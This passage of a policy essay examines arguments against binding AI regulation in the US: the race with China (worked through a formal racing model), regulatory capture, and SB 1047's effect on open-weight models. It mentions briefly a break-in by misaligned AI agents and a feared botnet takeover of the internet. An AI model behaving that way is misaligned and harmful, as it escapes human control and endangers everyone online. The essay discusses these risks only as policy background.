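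It is also unclear how hard China is racing. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and that Beijing has not moved to pool the country's computing power to build either. If so, s is lower than American politicians assume. But a government that isn't worried about superintelligence may also see little need for a treaty on it. Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, finds it puzzling that a state so willing to suppress other potential harms hasn't tried to slow AI research.

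### Whether speed makes a country safer

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, rejects the idea that giving up safety rules makes a country more secure. One of his objections is that a lead in AI doesn't last, so it makes no sense to give up permanent safety for one. On one measure, the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months.

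This objection works well against the commercial version of the race argument, since a company can't build a lasting monopoly on a few months' lead. It is weaker against someone who thinks the first developer of very powerful AI will gain a permanent advantage. In that case, the lead only has to last until that AI is built, which Amodei thinks may be a year or two away.

Abiri's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that racing without safeguards gives rivals the same dangerous tools. Drafting makes this worse, because each American advance helps Chinese labs reach the next one. 80,000 Hours expects China to match Claude Mythos within months of its appearance. An American company that skips precautions to move faster may therefore make the danger arrive sooner in both countries, while its lead stays about the same.

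*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this kind of race. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

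If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ / (e × n)

whenever this is above zero. Here n is the number of teams, e is enmity, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. With μ and e both at 1, two teams face a 50 percent chance of disaster and five teams face 80 percent. Halving the enmity cuts those figures to zero and 60 percent. More teams and more hostility make things worse because each team has more to gain from cutting corners.

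When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If a rule forces only the leader up to 0.8, the second team can win by dropping its own safety level to just under 0.5, and it prefers to do so. The chance of disaster then rises to about 50 percent. This is a precise version of the race argument. If the rule bound both teams at 0.8, the chance would fall to 20 percent.

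But the same model supports a domestic rule, because the leading American labs are chiefly racing each other. Suppose the best American lab is 0.1 ahead of its closest American competitor and 0.5 ahead of the best Chinese lab, and enmity is 0.5 between the American labs and 1 between the countries. Without a rule, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2. A law that required 0.5 of every American lab would not let the Chinese lab overtake, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80 percent to 50. The lead over China limits how strict the rule can be, but competition among American labs keeps their safety levels well below that limit.

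The numbers are only illustrations, and the model leaves out a great deal. It has one winner and one finish line, and it assumes a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. Some precautions barely slow a team, and then the ceiling matters less. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams in the model generally take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, so a law that made labs publish how strong their unreleased models were could intensify the race. A duty to publish safety procedures would not have this problem.

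### Slowing down while holding the lead

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a way to slow down without giving China the lead. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for changing course: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

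He proposed three steps that companies and governments could take in any order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help because competition law makes some of these agreements difficult. The United States would also seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as possible. None of these steps would halt training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to protect American models better against theft and unauthorized distillation.

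In terms of the inequality, Amodei believes that k is large and d is small. He wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Export controls are meant to lower s as well. If they halved a Chinese developer's chance of leading, from 20 to 10 percent, the total risk in the earlier example would fall from 12 to 11 percent. A rule that cut the American risk by two points but lowered the American chance of leading by five would have the same effect. Doing both would bring the total risk down to 9.8 percent.

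Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. Musk agreed that development needed to slow down, and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also supported the proposal. Zuckerberg and Huang dissented. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns. His reason, which has nothing to do with China, amounts to saying that companies can be trusted to hold back when they should. That would have to be true of his competitors as well.

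The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if export controls slow China more than safety work slows America. A more serious problem is that the controls may make China less willing to cooperate. After Amodei's essay appeared, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused him of trying to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Sacks has argued that it is better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to push China into making its own. But Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations.

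Amodei's position also explains why he can ask for rules and still reject a halt. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law with mandatory risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. It calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. If America alone stopped for good, its chance of leading would fall to nearly zero, so the left side of the inequality would vanish and the halt would raise the total risk whenever qB was higher than qA.

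A rule that slowed progress a little would not have this problem. It might also lead Chinese labs to adopt American safety methods, which would lower qB, the Chinese risk. In the first example, lowering qB by half a point would reduce the cut needed in the American risk from about 0.7 points to 0.5.

### An agreement with Beijing

If both countries adopted the same rule, neither would lose ground to the other because of it. In the example, a rule that cuts each side's risk by two points lowers the total risk from 12 to 10 percent. Adopting the rule in America alone would lower the total to 11 percent if d is five points but raise it to 12.8 percent if d is 20. The more someone believes that American rules would help China, the more they should value an agreement between the two countries.

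Cheating reduces that value. In the pessimistic case, where d is 20 points, suppose that China either keeps the agreement or ignores it completely. Signing then lowers the expected risk as long as the chance that China complies is above about 29 percent, so it can help even if China is more likely to cheat than comply. The chance that China complies depends on whether each side can check on the other.

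According to ABC News, Amodei's essay describes several levels of agreement. A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. A shared duty to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he compared to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles, would be harder still.

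Satellites could count missile launchers, but nobody can see from outside what a data center is doing. The New Indian Express makes this objection and notes that the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because the two sides couldn't reliably detect them. Anyone who wants a speed limit should therefore support work on ways to verify it. Fist and colleagues recommend developing such technology for countries that don't trust each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a treaty to hold off superintelligence until someone can build it safely, with a plan to phase in the treaty and methods for locating existing AI chips.

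The two governments have at least started to talk. During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and further cooperation on AI. Before the talks, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had urged both sides to share their worries about losing control of AI and to begin discussing its pace, though it expected no treaty. In October Huang called for working with China on AI safety. Sharing incident data may matter more than it sounds. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a country that is behind keeps racing while the leader pauses. That country stops when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't have the same effect.

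A government should still act during talks. In *America First*, mtslive asked in August whether the United States could slow down without any agreement, since it believes no other country can produce a frontier model. If the ChinaTalk estimates are roughly right, the United States could probably slow down for testing before release without one.

### What the argument demands of someone who uses it

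A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at ten percent can consistently oppose a rule because it would help China, but only if they claim that catastrophe is noticeably more likely under Chinese leadership and explain why. They must also claim that the rule would erase a large part of the lead, which for a useful rule means months of delay. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would almost certainly end in disaster can make the argument with a smaller d, as the table shows, but would have an even stronger reason to want a deal with Beijing.

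Amodei and Musk are the two executives who have put the risk at ten percent or more. Musk accepts a slowdown, so he doesn't need the argument about China. Amodei relies on it more openly, using it to oppose stopping AI development while asking for binding rules on American companies. He supports measures to hold the lead and wants an agreement with China, as the argument requires. The weak point is his confidence that those measures and the diplomacy can succeed together.

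Altman has given no figure, but he has warned of AI ending very badly, so the test still fairly applies to his 2025 testimony. His objection to approval could have been consistent if he had thought it would set America back many months. That reasoning would also have committed him to seeking an agreement with China, but he told the senators to worry about losing the race. By September 2026 he was calling for a compact between Washington and Beijing and had suggested it could win Trump the Nobel Peace Prize. That position is more consistent for someone who fears both the technology and a Chinese lead.

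Trump has opened a channel to China but still resists binding rules at home. He calls fear of AI a "hoax", so the ten percent test doesn't apply to him. It does apply to any executive who shares his slogan, "whoever wins AI, wins", while believing the risk is high, because the slogan ignores the possibility that nobody wins.

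## The argument that regulation protects the largest companies

Other opponents of binding rules focus on competition within the United States, where they expect the biggest AI companies to help write the rules and then use them to hold back smaller competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to serve themselves. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, uses the term only when industry influence on policymakers produces a policy that goes against the public interest, so lobbying that leads to a good law does not count.

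### Stigler and Yandle

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can keep new firms out of a market in ways companies can't. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an American airline, had not let in a new major airline since 1938. Industries tend to win this kind of protection because companies have enough at stake to organize for it, while customers lose only a few dollars each and don't organize against it.

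Bruce Yandle, another economist, added sincere believers to the story in 1983. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because nobody could buy a legal drink that day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat in public, and the two groups never had to meet. The bootleggers' support for the bans doesn't show whether the Baptists were right about drink.

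Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, applied Yandle's story to AI in a June 2023 essay. His Baptists were people who sincerely fear the technology. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a small cartel of AI vendors and shut out start-ups. He cited the banking laws passed after the 2008 crisis as a precedent, because the largest banks later grew larger.

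Andreessen had money at stake too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of accusations of regulatory capture that seem to serve the accuser's own interests, including his and Yann LeCun's. A self-serving accusation can still be true, so the rules themselves need checking.

### Higher costs for rivals, or control in a few hands

People who complain about regulatory capture may mean that rules raise small developers' costs, or that rules give a few companies control over AI. LeCun, then at Meta, made both complaints in October 2023, when he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture and warned that a small number of companies would end up controlling AI.

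David Sacks has also made both arguments. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC*. In August 2026 he called the proposed AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licenses. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he added that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks's side considers it "too powerful to centralize".

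Jensen Huang said in June 2025 that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying anything like that. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent auditors in September 2026 but insisted that AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" (Huang and Isaac, *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*).

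For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at ten percent, the complaint about costs is much weaker than the other one. These costs are ordinary business losses, like sales lost to China. Having fewer competitors might even reduce the risk, as it did in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues.

Concentrated control can itself be a risk, because a small group might use AI to take power permanently. Suppose an executive's ten percent risk estimate consists of seven points for accidents and misuse and three for such a takeover. A rule that cut the risk of accidents and misuse by a tenth but raised the takeover risk by a quarter would bring the total to 10.05 percent, slightly higher than before. If better drafting halved the increase in takeover risk, the total would fall to about 9.7 percent. The executive could therefore consistently oppose the first version but would have good reason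 to support the second.

The calculation assumes that the rule concentrates control. Whether it does depends mostly on whom it covers and who enforces it.

### What the size thresholds do

The proposals now in dispute mostly exempt small companies. SB 53 requires a safety framework only from developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic's draft bill also has a size test. OpenAI's request of September 2026 concerned the most powerful models.

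Stigler's model fits a licensing rule far better, because a license is permission to enter the market. Altman asked for a licensing rule in May 2023, although he told senators that new rules should not hold back smaller companies. His proposal comes closer to what Andreessen described than anything OpenAI or Anthropic asked for in 2026.

A compute threshold also exempts small developers from a rule, at least for a while. If a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10^26 operations, the usual threshold, would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost nearly $140 million. Few start-ups can pay that. But if the price of computation fell by 30 percent a year, the same training run would cost about $23 million after five years, and the rule would begin to cover companies that its drafters meant to exempt. A revenue test doesn't have this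 problem, but on its own it would cover a bank that has never trained a model, so there is good reason to require both.

Even with thresholds, compliance costs can weigh more heavily on developers just above the cutoff than on the largest companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 4 percent of the revenue of a developer that has just reached $500 million, but only 0.1 percent of the revenue of one that earns $20 billion. The companies most likely to overtake the leaders are often the smaller ones that have just crossed the threshold. Duties that grow with size, as in the FRONTIER Act, reduce the gap, and so would a fee set as a share of revenue.

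Even for those companies, paperwork is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A developer with a research budget of $1 billion would spend 2 percent of it on a $20 million compliance bill. It would have to spend most of the rest on chips and researchers with or without the law. A few companies already controlled frontier AI before any American state regulated it.

### What the experts feared in 2024

Wei and colleagues studied how regulatory capture might happen in American AI policy. In January and February 2024, the first author held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks in the United States, Britain and the European Union. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They granted the interviewees anonymity, showed them a list of ways in which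 companies influence policy, and asked which mattered most.

Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, the opposite of what Andreessen described. This could happen, for example, through exemptions written for particular companies, duties moved from model developers to the businesses that use the models, or reliance on self-regulation. One expert described how companies had tried to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that it would cover fewer models. Depending on who sets it, a threshold can therefore protect small firms or let large ones avoid the rules.

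The interviewees mentioned these channels of influence most often:

| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which issues policymakers take up | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and taking part in rule-making | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence over researchers whom policymakers consult | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers get to know | 9 |
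| Status | Policymakers' deference to prestigious people | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence over the press | 7 |

Most of the experts interviewed did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and drawn partly from the researchers' own contacts, and the interviews took place before the fights over SB 1047 and SB 53 and before Trump returned to office. The counts show which channels these experts considered important, but they don't measure how much influence companies had through each one.

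In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 instances of what they count as capture. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. The total depends on the researchers' definition of capture, which includes disputed readings of copyright and labor law. But all three justifications are arguments for fewer rules, which fits what the experts expected in 2024.

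### A moat or an accepted cost

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. Darren Kimura, who runs the software company AI Squared, told Fortune that the change could create a regulatory "moat" and would push costs onto independent developers and "smaller upstarts". He also thought increasingly advanced models might need such protections, and said "both of those statements can exist at the same time" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

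SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies above the $500 million line, so the upstarts in Kimura's argument would face them only if legislators later lowered the line or the duties spread some other way, such as through customers who demand the same standard from everyone. OpenAI made the argument about small firms against state rules in 2025, telling Governor Newsom that large companies could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

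OpenAI may also be accepting a burden by making its request. It said that tighter security for its own training and testing had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and required a meaningful amount of computing power. A company that already takes such measures has a reason to want its rivals to take them too, because a laboratory that slows down for safety falls behind if the others don't. That reason is compatible with believing in the danger.

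A third explanation is reputation. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the request could help OpenAI show investors and regulators that it takes safety seriously after the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times, some critics say the same of Amodei and Altman's September calls for a slowdown, which came shortly before their companies expected to go public and before the midterm elections.

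Most of the largest AI companies have spent years resisting binding rules, which suggests that the rules would do little to protect them from competitors. Backers of AI companies, including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have paid for political campaigns against strict state laws. The large companies would gain little from losing their small competitors, which helps explain the resistance. In a hypothetical $100 billion market where six large companies share 95 percent equally and small ones have the rest, a rule that drove every small company out of business would bring each large one at most about $830 million in extra revenue. If the rule exempted small companies, the large ones would gain nothing from it and still pay to comply. In either case, the rule would apply equally to the six large companies, which are one another's main rivals.

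A large company that supports a rule with real exemptions for small companies is probably not trying to drive start-ups out of the market. It may still prefer the rule to something stricter, or want a say in the details once some law looks inevitable. A company that asks legislators to drop the exemptions, or to adopt a test that only its own product can pass, deserves much more suspicion.

Companies also differ in what they gain from having many developers. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of them, so anything that reduces its number of customers costs it money, whichever laboratory leads. Huang said in September 2026 that he wanted no new AI laws, a position that would make commercial sense even if he had never thought about catastrophe.

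That September, Sacks objected that companies which really wanted to slow down could simply agree not to build superintelligence, and that demanding regulation first would "look like blackmail". But an agreement among the leading laboratories to hold back their products would be close to a cartel, which competition law exists to prevent. Amodei asked the government to let laboratories coordinate on safety and pace. This part of his plan is the most open to the charge of regulatory capture, because a few companies would be setting limits together. Outsiders could more easily challenge the same limits if a statute set them in public.

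### The White House lunch

In 2026 the companies with the most direct access to the president used it to loosen rules. In May, Trump abruptly postponed an executive order that would have created a government testing regime for advanced models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* that Zuckerberg and Sacks played a key role in lobbying against it. During the year, a mandatory 90-day review of new models became a voluntary 30-day review, according to The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*.

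The argument then moved to self-regulation. Hassabis had proposed a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. More than 3,000 firms fund FINRA and have representatives on its board, and it answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI body would test advanced models before wide release, whereas FINRA has little involvement in approving new investment products. Because there are few frontier developers, each would also pay a much larger share of the AI regulator's budget than a typical brokerage pays of FINRA's.

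Sacks preferred an even lighter model, the film industry's voluntary ratings. He argued in August that those ratings had prevented more intrusive government action, and said that Musk supported his approach.

In the week of 17 August, Trump and Zuckerberg discussed the proposed regulator by phone. According to The Next Web, one anonymous source told Politico that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another said that he did not ask Trump to change course, but wanted anyone appointed to the body to share the president's light-touch approach. If the second account is right, he was trying to influence who would staff his own regulator, which is one of the most common ways for an industry to capture a regulator. Meta declined to comment. In public that month, Zuckerberg objected that delaying a model by even a month would put American leadership over China at risk.

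The lunch took place on 29 September, the day after OpenAI canceled the release of a new model that had failed to meet the company's safety standards. Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left, while Amodei sat far down the table, according to The Straits Times' *How seating at Trump’s AI luncheon reveals who has the President’s ear*. Brockman represented OpenAI. Zuckerberg, Nadella, Google's Sundar Pichai, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Vice President JD Vance also attended.

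*Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that Zuckerberg had drafted the accord and Huang helped persuade the AI laboratories to back it. It also relays a Wall Street Journal account that, just after the executives agreed to sign, Huang and others questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and he replied that it was important to be honest. The Next Web, which published the article, had not verified the Journal's account.

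The accord asks companies to adopt internal safety controls, undergo reviews by independent outside auditors, and have their boards consider the findings. The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026) reports that it also leaves room "to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. Musk said the executives had agreed to grade "each other's homework", though the text provides for outside auditors. Trump told reporters that the Justice Department and the FBI already amounted to regulation, according to AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

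The lunch produced neither a FINRA-style body nor a ratings board. Microsoft and Amazon, whose leaders had attended, did not sign the accord. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told AP that the Biden-era voluntary commitments had at least included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the new accord lacks.

Several things the experts feared in 2024 happened together in this episode. A large company wrote the text, a supplier to the whole industry gathered support for it, and the outcome was self-regulation. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, this counts as capture if the accord goes against the public interest. Someone who thinks AI is safe could argue that it doesn't, but an executive who believes in a ten percent risk would find that hard to argue because nobody can enforce the accord.

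### Altman's October remarks

Altman made the complaint about control in an October 2026 interview with Politico's Decoded newsletter. According to the Hungarian news site Infostart, he said the world would have to accept some bad consequences in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to run their own lives. He said that letting one San Francisco laboratory hold the technology and hand out its benefits, in order to avoid the risks, would be a completely unacceptable bargain. He described this as a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, and said he expected people to do vastly more good than harm with AI. Earlier, but after Amodei's June essay, he had complained about people who would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", a remark SiliconANGLE took to be about Amodei.

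His objection makes sense against a company that keeps its strongest model to itself, but it is much weaker against a binding rule. Anthropic's draft would apply to every large developer, including OpenAI, and a federal judge would have to approve any suspension of a model. Without such a law, the laboratories largely decide who gets the strongest models, as OpenAI did when it canceled its release. Public tests and court review would partly address the worry that one company will hold the technology.

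Altman's expectation that good uses will outnumber bad ones is a sensible reply to fears about fraud or cheating, where each bad user does limited harm and people can recover. But if one person in a million could use a model to start a pandemic, the good done by the other 999,999 would not undo it. Someone who believes in a ten percent risk must think at least one harm of this kind is plausible.

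### Rules that are hard to capture

Capture is a real danger for any AI regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who recognize how little they know turn to the companies they regulate for advice. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies whose income AI threatens would also have reason to press a central regulator, and might want it to block useful products.

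These are good arguments for a narrow mandate. A regulator that may act only on a few catastrophic dangers could do little for a law firm that wants to keep chatbots from giving legal advice. The fixed list of four dangers in Amodei's proposal is a strength here, though it looked like a weakness when the worry was lock-in.

The main proposals give the largest companies different openings.

| Arrangement | Who judges the model | If a company refuses to cooperate | How large companies could bend it |
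|---|---|---|---|
| License to build frontier models (Altman, May 2023) | A public agency | It can lose its license | Entry conditions only they can meet |
| FINRA-style body (Hassabis, July 2026) | A body run by industry and government | Depends on the powers it receives | Board seats and funding |
| Film-style ratings (Sacks, August 2026) | An industry association | No legal penalty | They write the standards |
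| Review by rivals (Musk, July 2026) | Competing laboratories | Rivals can go to the government | Obstructing a competitor, or trading favors |
| Registered evaluators (Anthropic's draft, November 2026) | Outside evaluators | Legal duties, and court-approved suspension for a few dangers | Influence over the evaluators |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | The company, its auditors and its board | No legal penalty | One of them drafted it |

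A law can remove many of these opportunities for capture. Government scientists can run some of the tests and publish the results. For outside evaluations, companies can pay into a common fund and a public office can assign the evaluators. After the 2008 crisis, the US Senate voted for a similar system for credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated. The final law only ordered a study, so lobbying can also defeat rules designed to prevent capture.

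Amodei's plan would embed evaluators in AI companies, with offices, access badges and company laptops, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). They would see far more than an auditor who visits once a year, but people who spend every day among a company's engineers may come to share the engineers' assumptions. Rotating evaluators regularly would help. Cutting off contact altogether would make things worse, because officials need the companies' knowledge. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, and they recommend building technical expertise inside government, funding researchers independently of the companies, and giving civil society better access to policymakers.

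If the risk is ten percent, someone who fears regulatory capture can consistently reject a particular rule, such as a license that only the incumbents could obtain, but should support a binding rule with size exemptions and tests that the companies don't control. Fear of capture can't justify preferring voluntary pledges by the same large companies, because pledges leave them with more control than any of these rules would.

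Most people who make the capture argument have never claimed a ten percent risk. Musk is the exception, and in 2024 he publicly backed SB 1047. If Sacks describes Musk's view correctly, Musk now favors a ratings scheme that companies could ignore. Musk's own proposal for review by rivals goes further because it lets them report concerns to the government. But the first judgment would still be made by the handful of companies that, according to the capture argument, people should distrust.

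## The argument that safety rules harm open models and open research

The most direct way to keep a few companies from controlling AI is to publish the models. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Opponents of binding rules say that safety laws would end such models, even if lawmakers did not intend this.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a user, repair a fault or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this to the copies on other people's machines. If a law requires developers to prevent misuse, or to be able to shut a model down, the only sure way to comply is not to publish. This would hurt universities and small firms most, because they build on models they could never afford to train. Supporters of open models add that it would make AI somewhat less safe for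 everyone, because outside researchers who can examine a model find flaws that its developer missed.

### The campaign against SB 1047

In June 2024 Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, sent Senator Wiener a letter about SB 1047. He complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of safety tests for which no benchmarks existed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta also predicted that developers would publish less for fear of being held legally responsible for what other people did with their models, according to a CalMatters report carried by Local News Matters. Wiener replied that his bill "doesn't ban open sourcing".

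Zuckerberg made a wider case in an essay that July, warning about concentrated power and arguing that openness was safer. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes his reasoning that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep criminals in check.

The AI Alliance, an association whose members include Meta and IBM, opposed an earlier version of the bill in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. It noted that developers had already uploaded more than 600 models derived from Meta's Llama 3, and it wanted lawmakers to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the models. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's aims but asked for changes to protect open-source developers. In a letter to Wiener that the House Science Committee Democrats published, Representative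 Lofgren favored monitoring open models over restricting them.

After the bill passed, an *Open Letter* asked Newsom to veto it because it would "stifle open-source AI development". The first three signatories were Berkeley professors, but most of the 228 people on the list in mid-September worked for companies or investors. One of the professors, Joseph Gonzalez, wrote that the bill would kill the open development that safety research depends on. LeCun signed as a professor at New York University, though he was also Meta's chief AI scientist. That June, he had written on X that making developers liable for other people's misuse would stop them from publishing models and would hurt academic research and start-ups.

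Regulating how AI is used, instead of the models themselves, works well for banks and hospitals, which will obey the rules. It does little to stop terrorists, who are already breaking the law, and the misuse that could kill millions would come from people like them.

The claim that scrutiny makes open models safer is partly right. Some research on how models work internally needs the weights, and companies that keep their weights private decide which outsiders may see them. But when outsiders find a flaw in ordinary open-source software, the maintainers release a fix and users install it, whereas a criminal who has downloaded a flawed model can keep using it. Zuckerberg's argument also assumes that defenders can turn extra computing power into protection. That is plausible for cyberattacks, because a defender's AI can find and repair weaknesses first, but much less plausible for an engineered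 virus that has already begun to spread.

### What the bill required of published models

Meta and the AI Alliance objected to earlier drafts. The Alliance understood the shutdown duty to cover every copy of a model and every model derived from it. An early version also counted a dangerous ability against a model even if the ability appeared only after fine-tuning (further training on new data), according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Legislators narrowed the duties before they passed the bill in late August. The table lists the requirements in the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

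| Duty of the original developer | Copies it controls | Copies others have downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | Yes | No |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | No |
| Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Yes | Yes |
| Withhold the model if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Yes | Yes |

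The final bill therefore resolved the complaint about shutdown, but the last two duties still applied to published models. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a copy that counted as its derivative, would cause or materially enable such a harm.

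The rule would have let a developer publish a model that had no such abilities. If a model did have them, a company that kept it on its own servers could have argued that filters and monitoring made the risk reasonable, while a company that published the weights would in practice have had to show that the risk was still reasonable after somebody removed the safeguards. Wiener was right that the bill didn't ban open models, but it would probably have stopped companies from publishing the most dangerous ones.

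The bill's reasonable-care test may also have been harder on open developers. A court could compare a developer's safety protocol with those of companies that had built comparably powerful models, and most of those companies could monitor their users. A developer was not responsible for a harm if the dangerous information was already public. But information from another model large enough to be covered by the bill did not count as public, so a company could not have defended a release by pointing to an equally dangerous Chinese model of that size.

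Someone who modified a published model would have taken over the developer's duties only if they spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $42 million at the chip prices used earlier. The drafters evidently meant the original developer to stay responsible for smaller modifications. But the bill defined a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that leaves out cheap modifications, which are by far the easiest to make. This looks like a drafting mistake, because the bill also required developers to test for the risks of later modification, including the removal of safeguards.

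Fortune (2024) reported that opponents feared liability for models that customers had modified, and the penalties help explain why. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for a $100 million model. The state could also have sought damages, which might have bankrupted the company after a disaster.

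Universities had much less to fear directly from the bill. It had no academic exemption, but it covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The AI Alliance said in its statement that no openly available model had yet reached 10^26 operations. Researchers who downloaded a model and adapted it on an ordinary budget would have had no duties under the bill. The bill also provided for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, preferably within the University of California, and reserved three of the nine seats on a new oversight board, two for academics and one for the open-source community. William Wang, a professor at UC Santa Barbara, wrote next to his signature on the veto letter that the bill would divert resources from the university's academic programs. But CalCompute could not begin without its own appropriation, and no other clause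 seems to have imposed costs on a university with an ordinary budget.

SB 1047 would have harmed universities and small firms only indirectly, if at all, because Meta and others might have withheld models. Ion Stoica, the first signatory of the veto letter, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and American developers still lost ground. Meta described the model it published in October 2026 only as the most capable open-weight model from the United States.

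### What Meta has published since 2024

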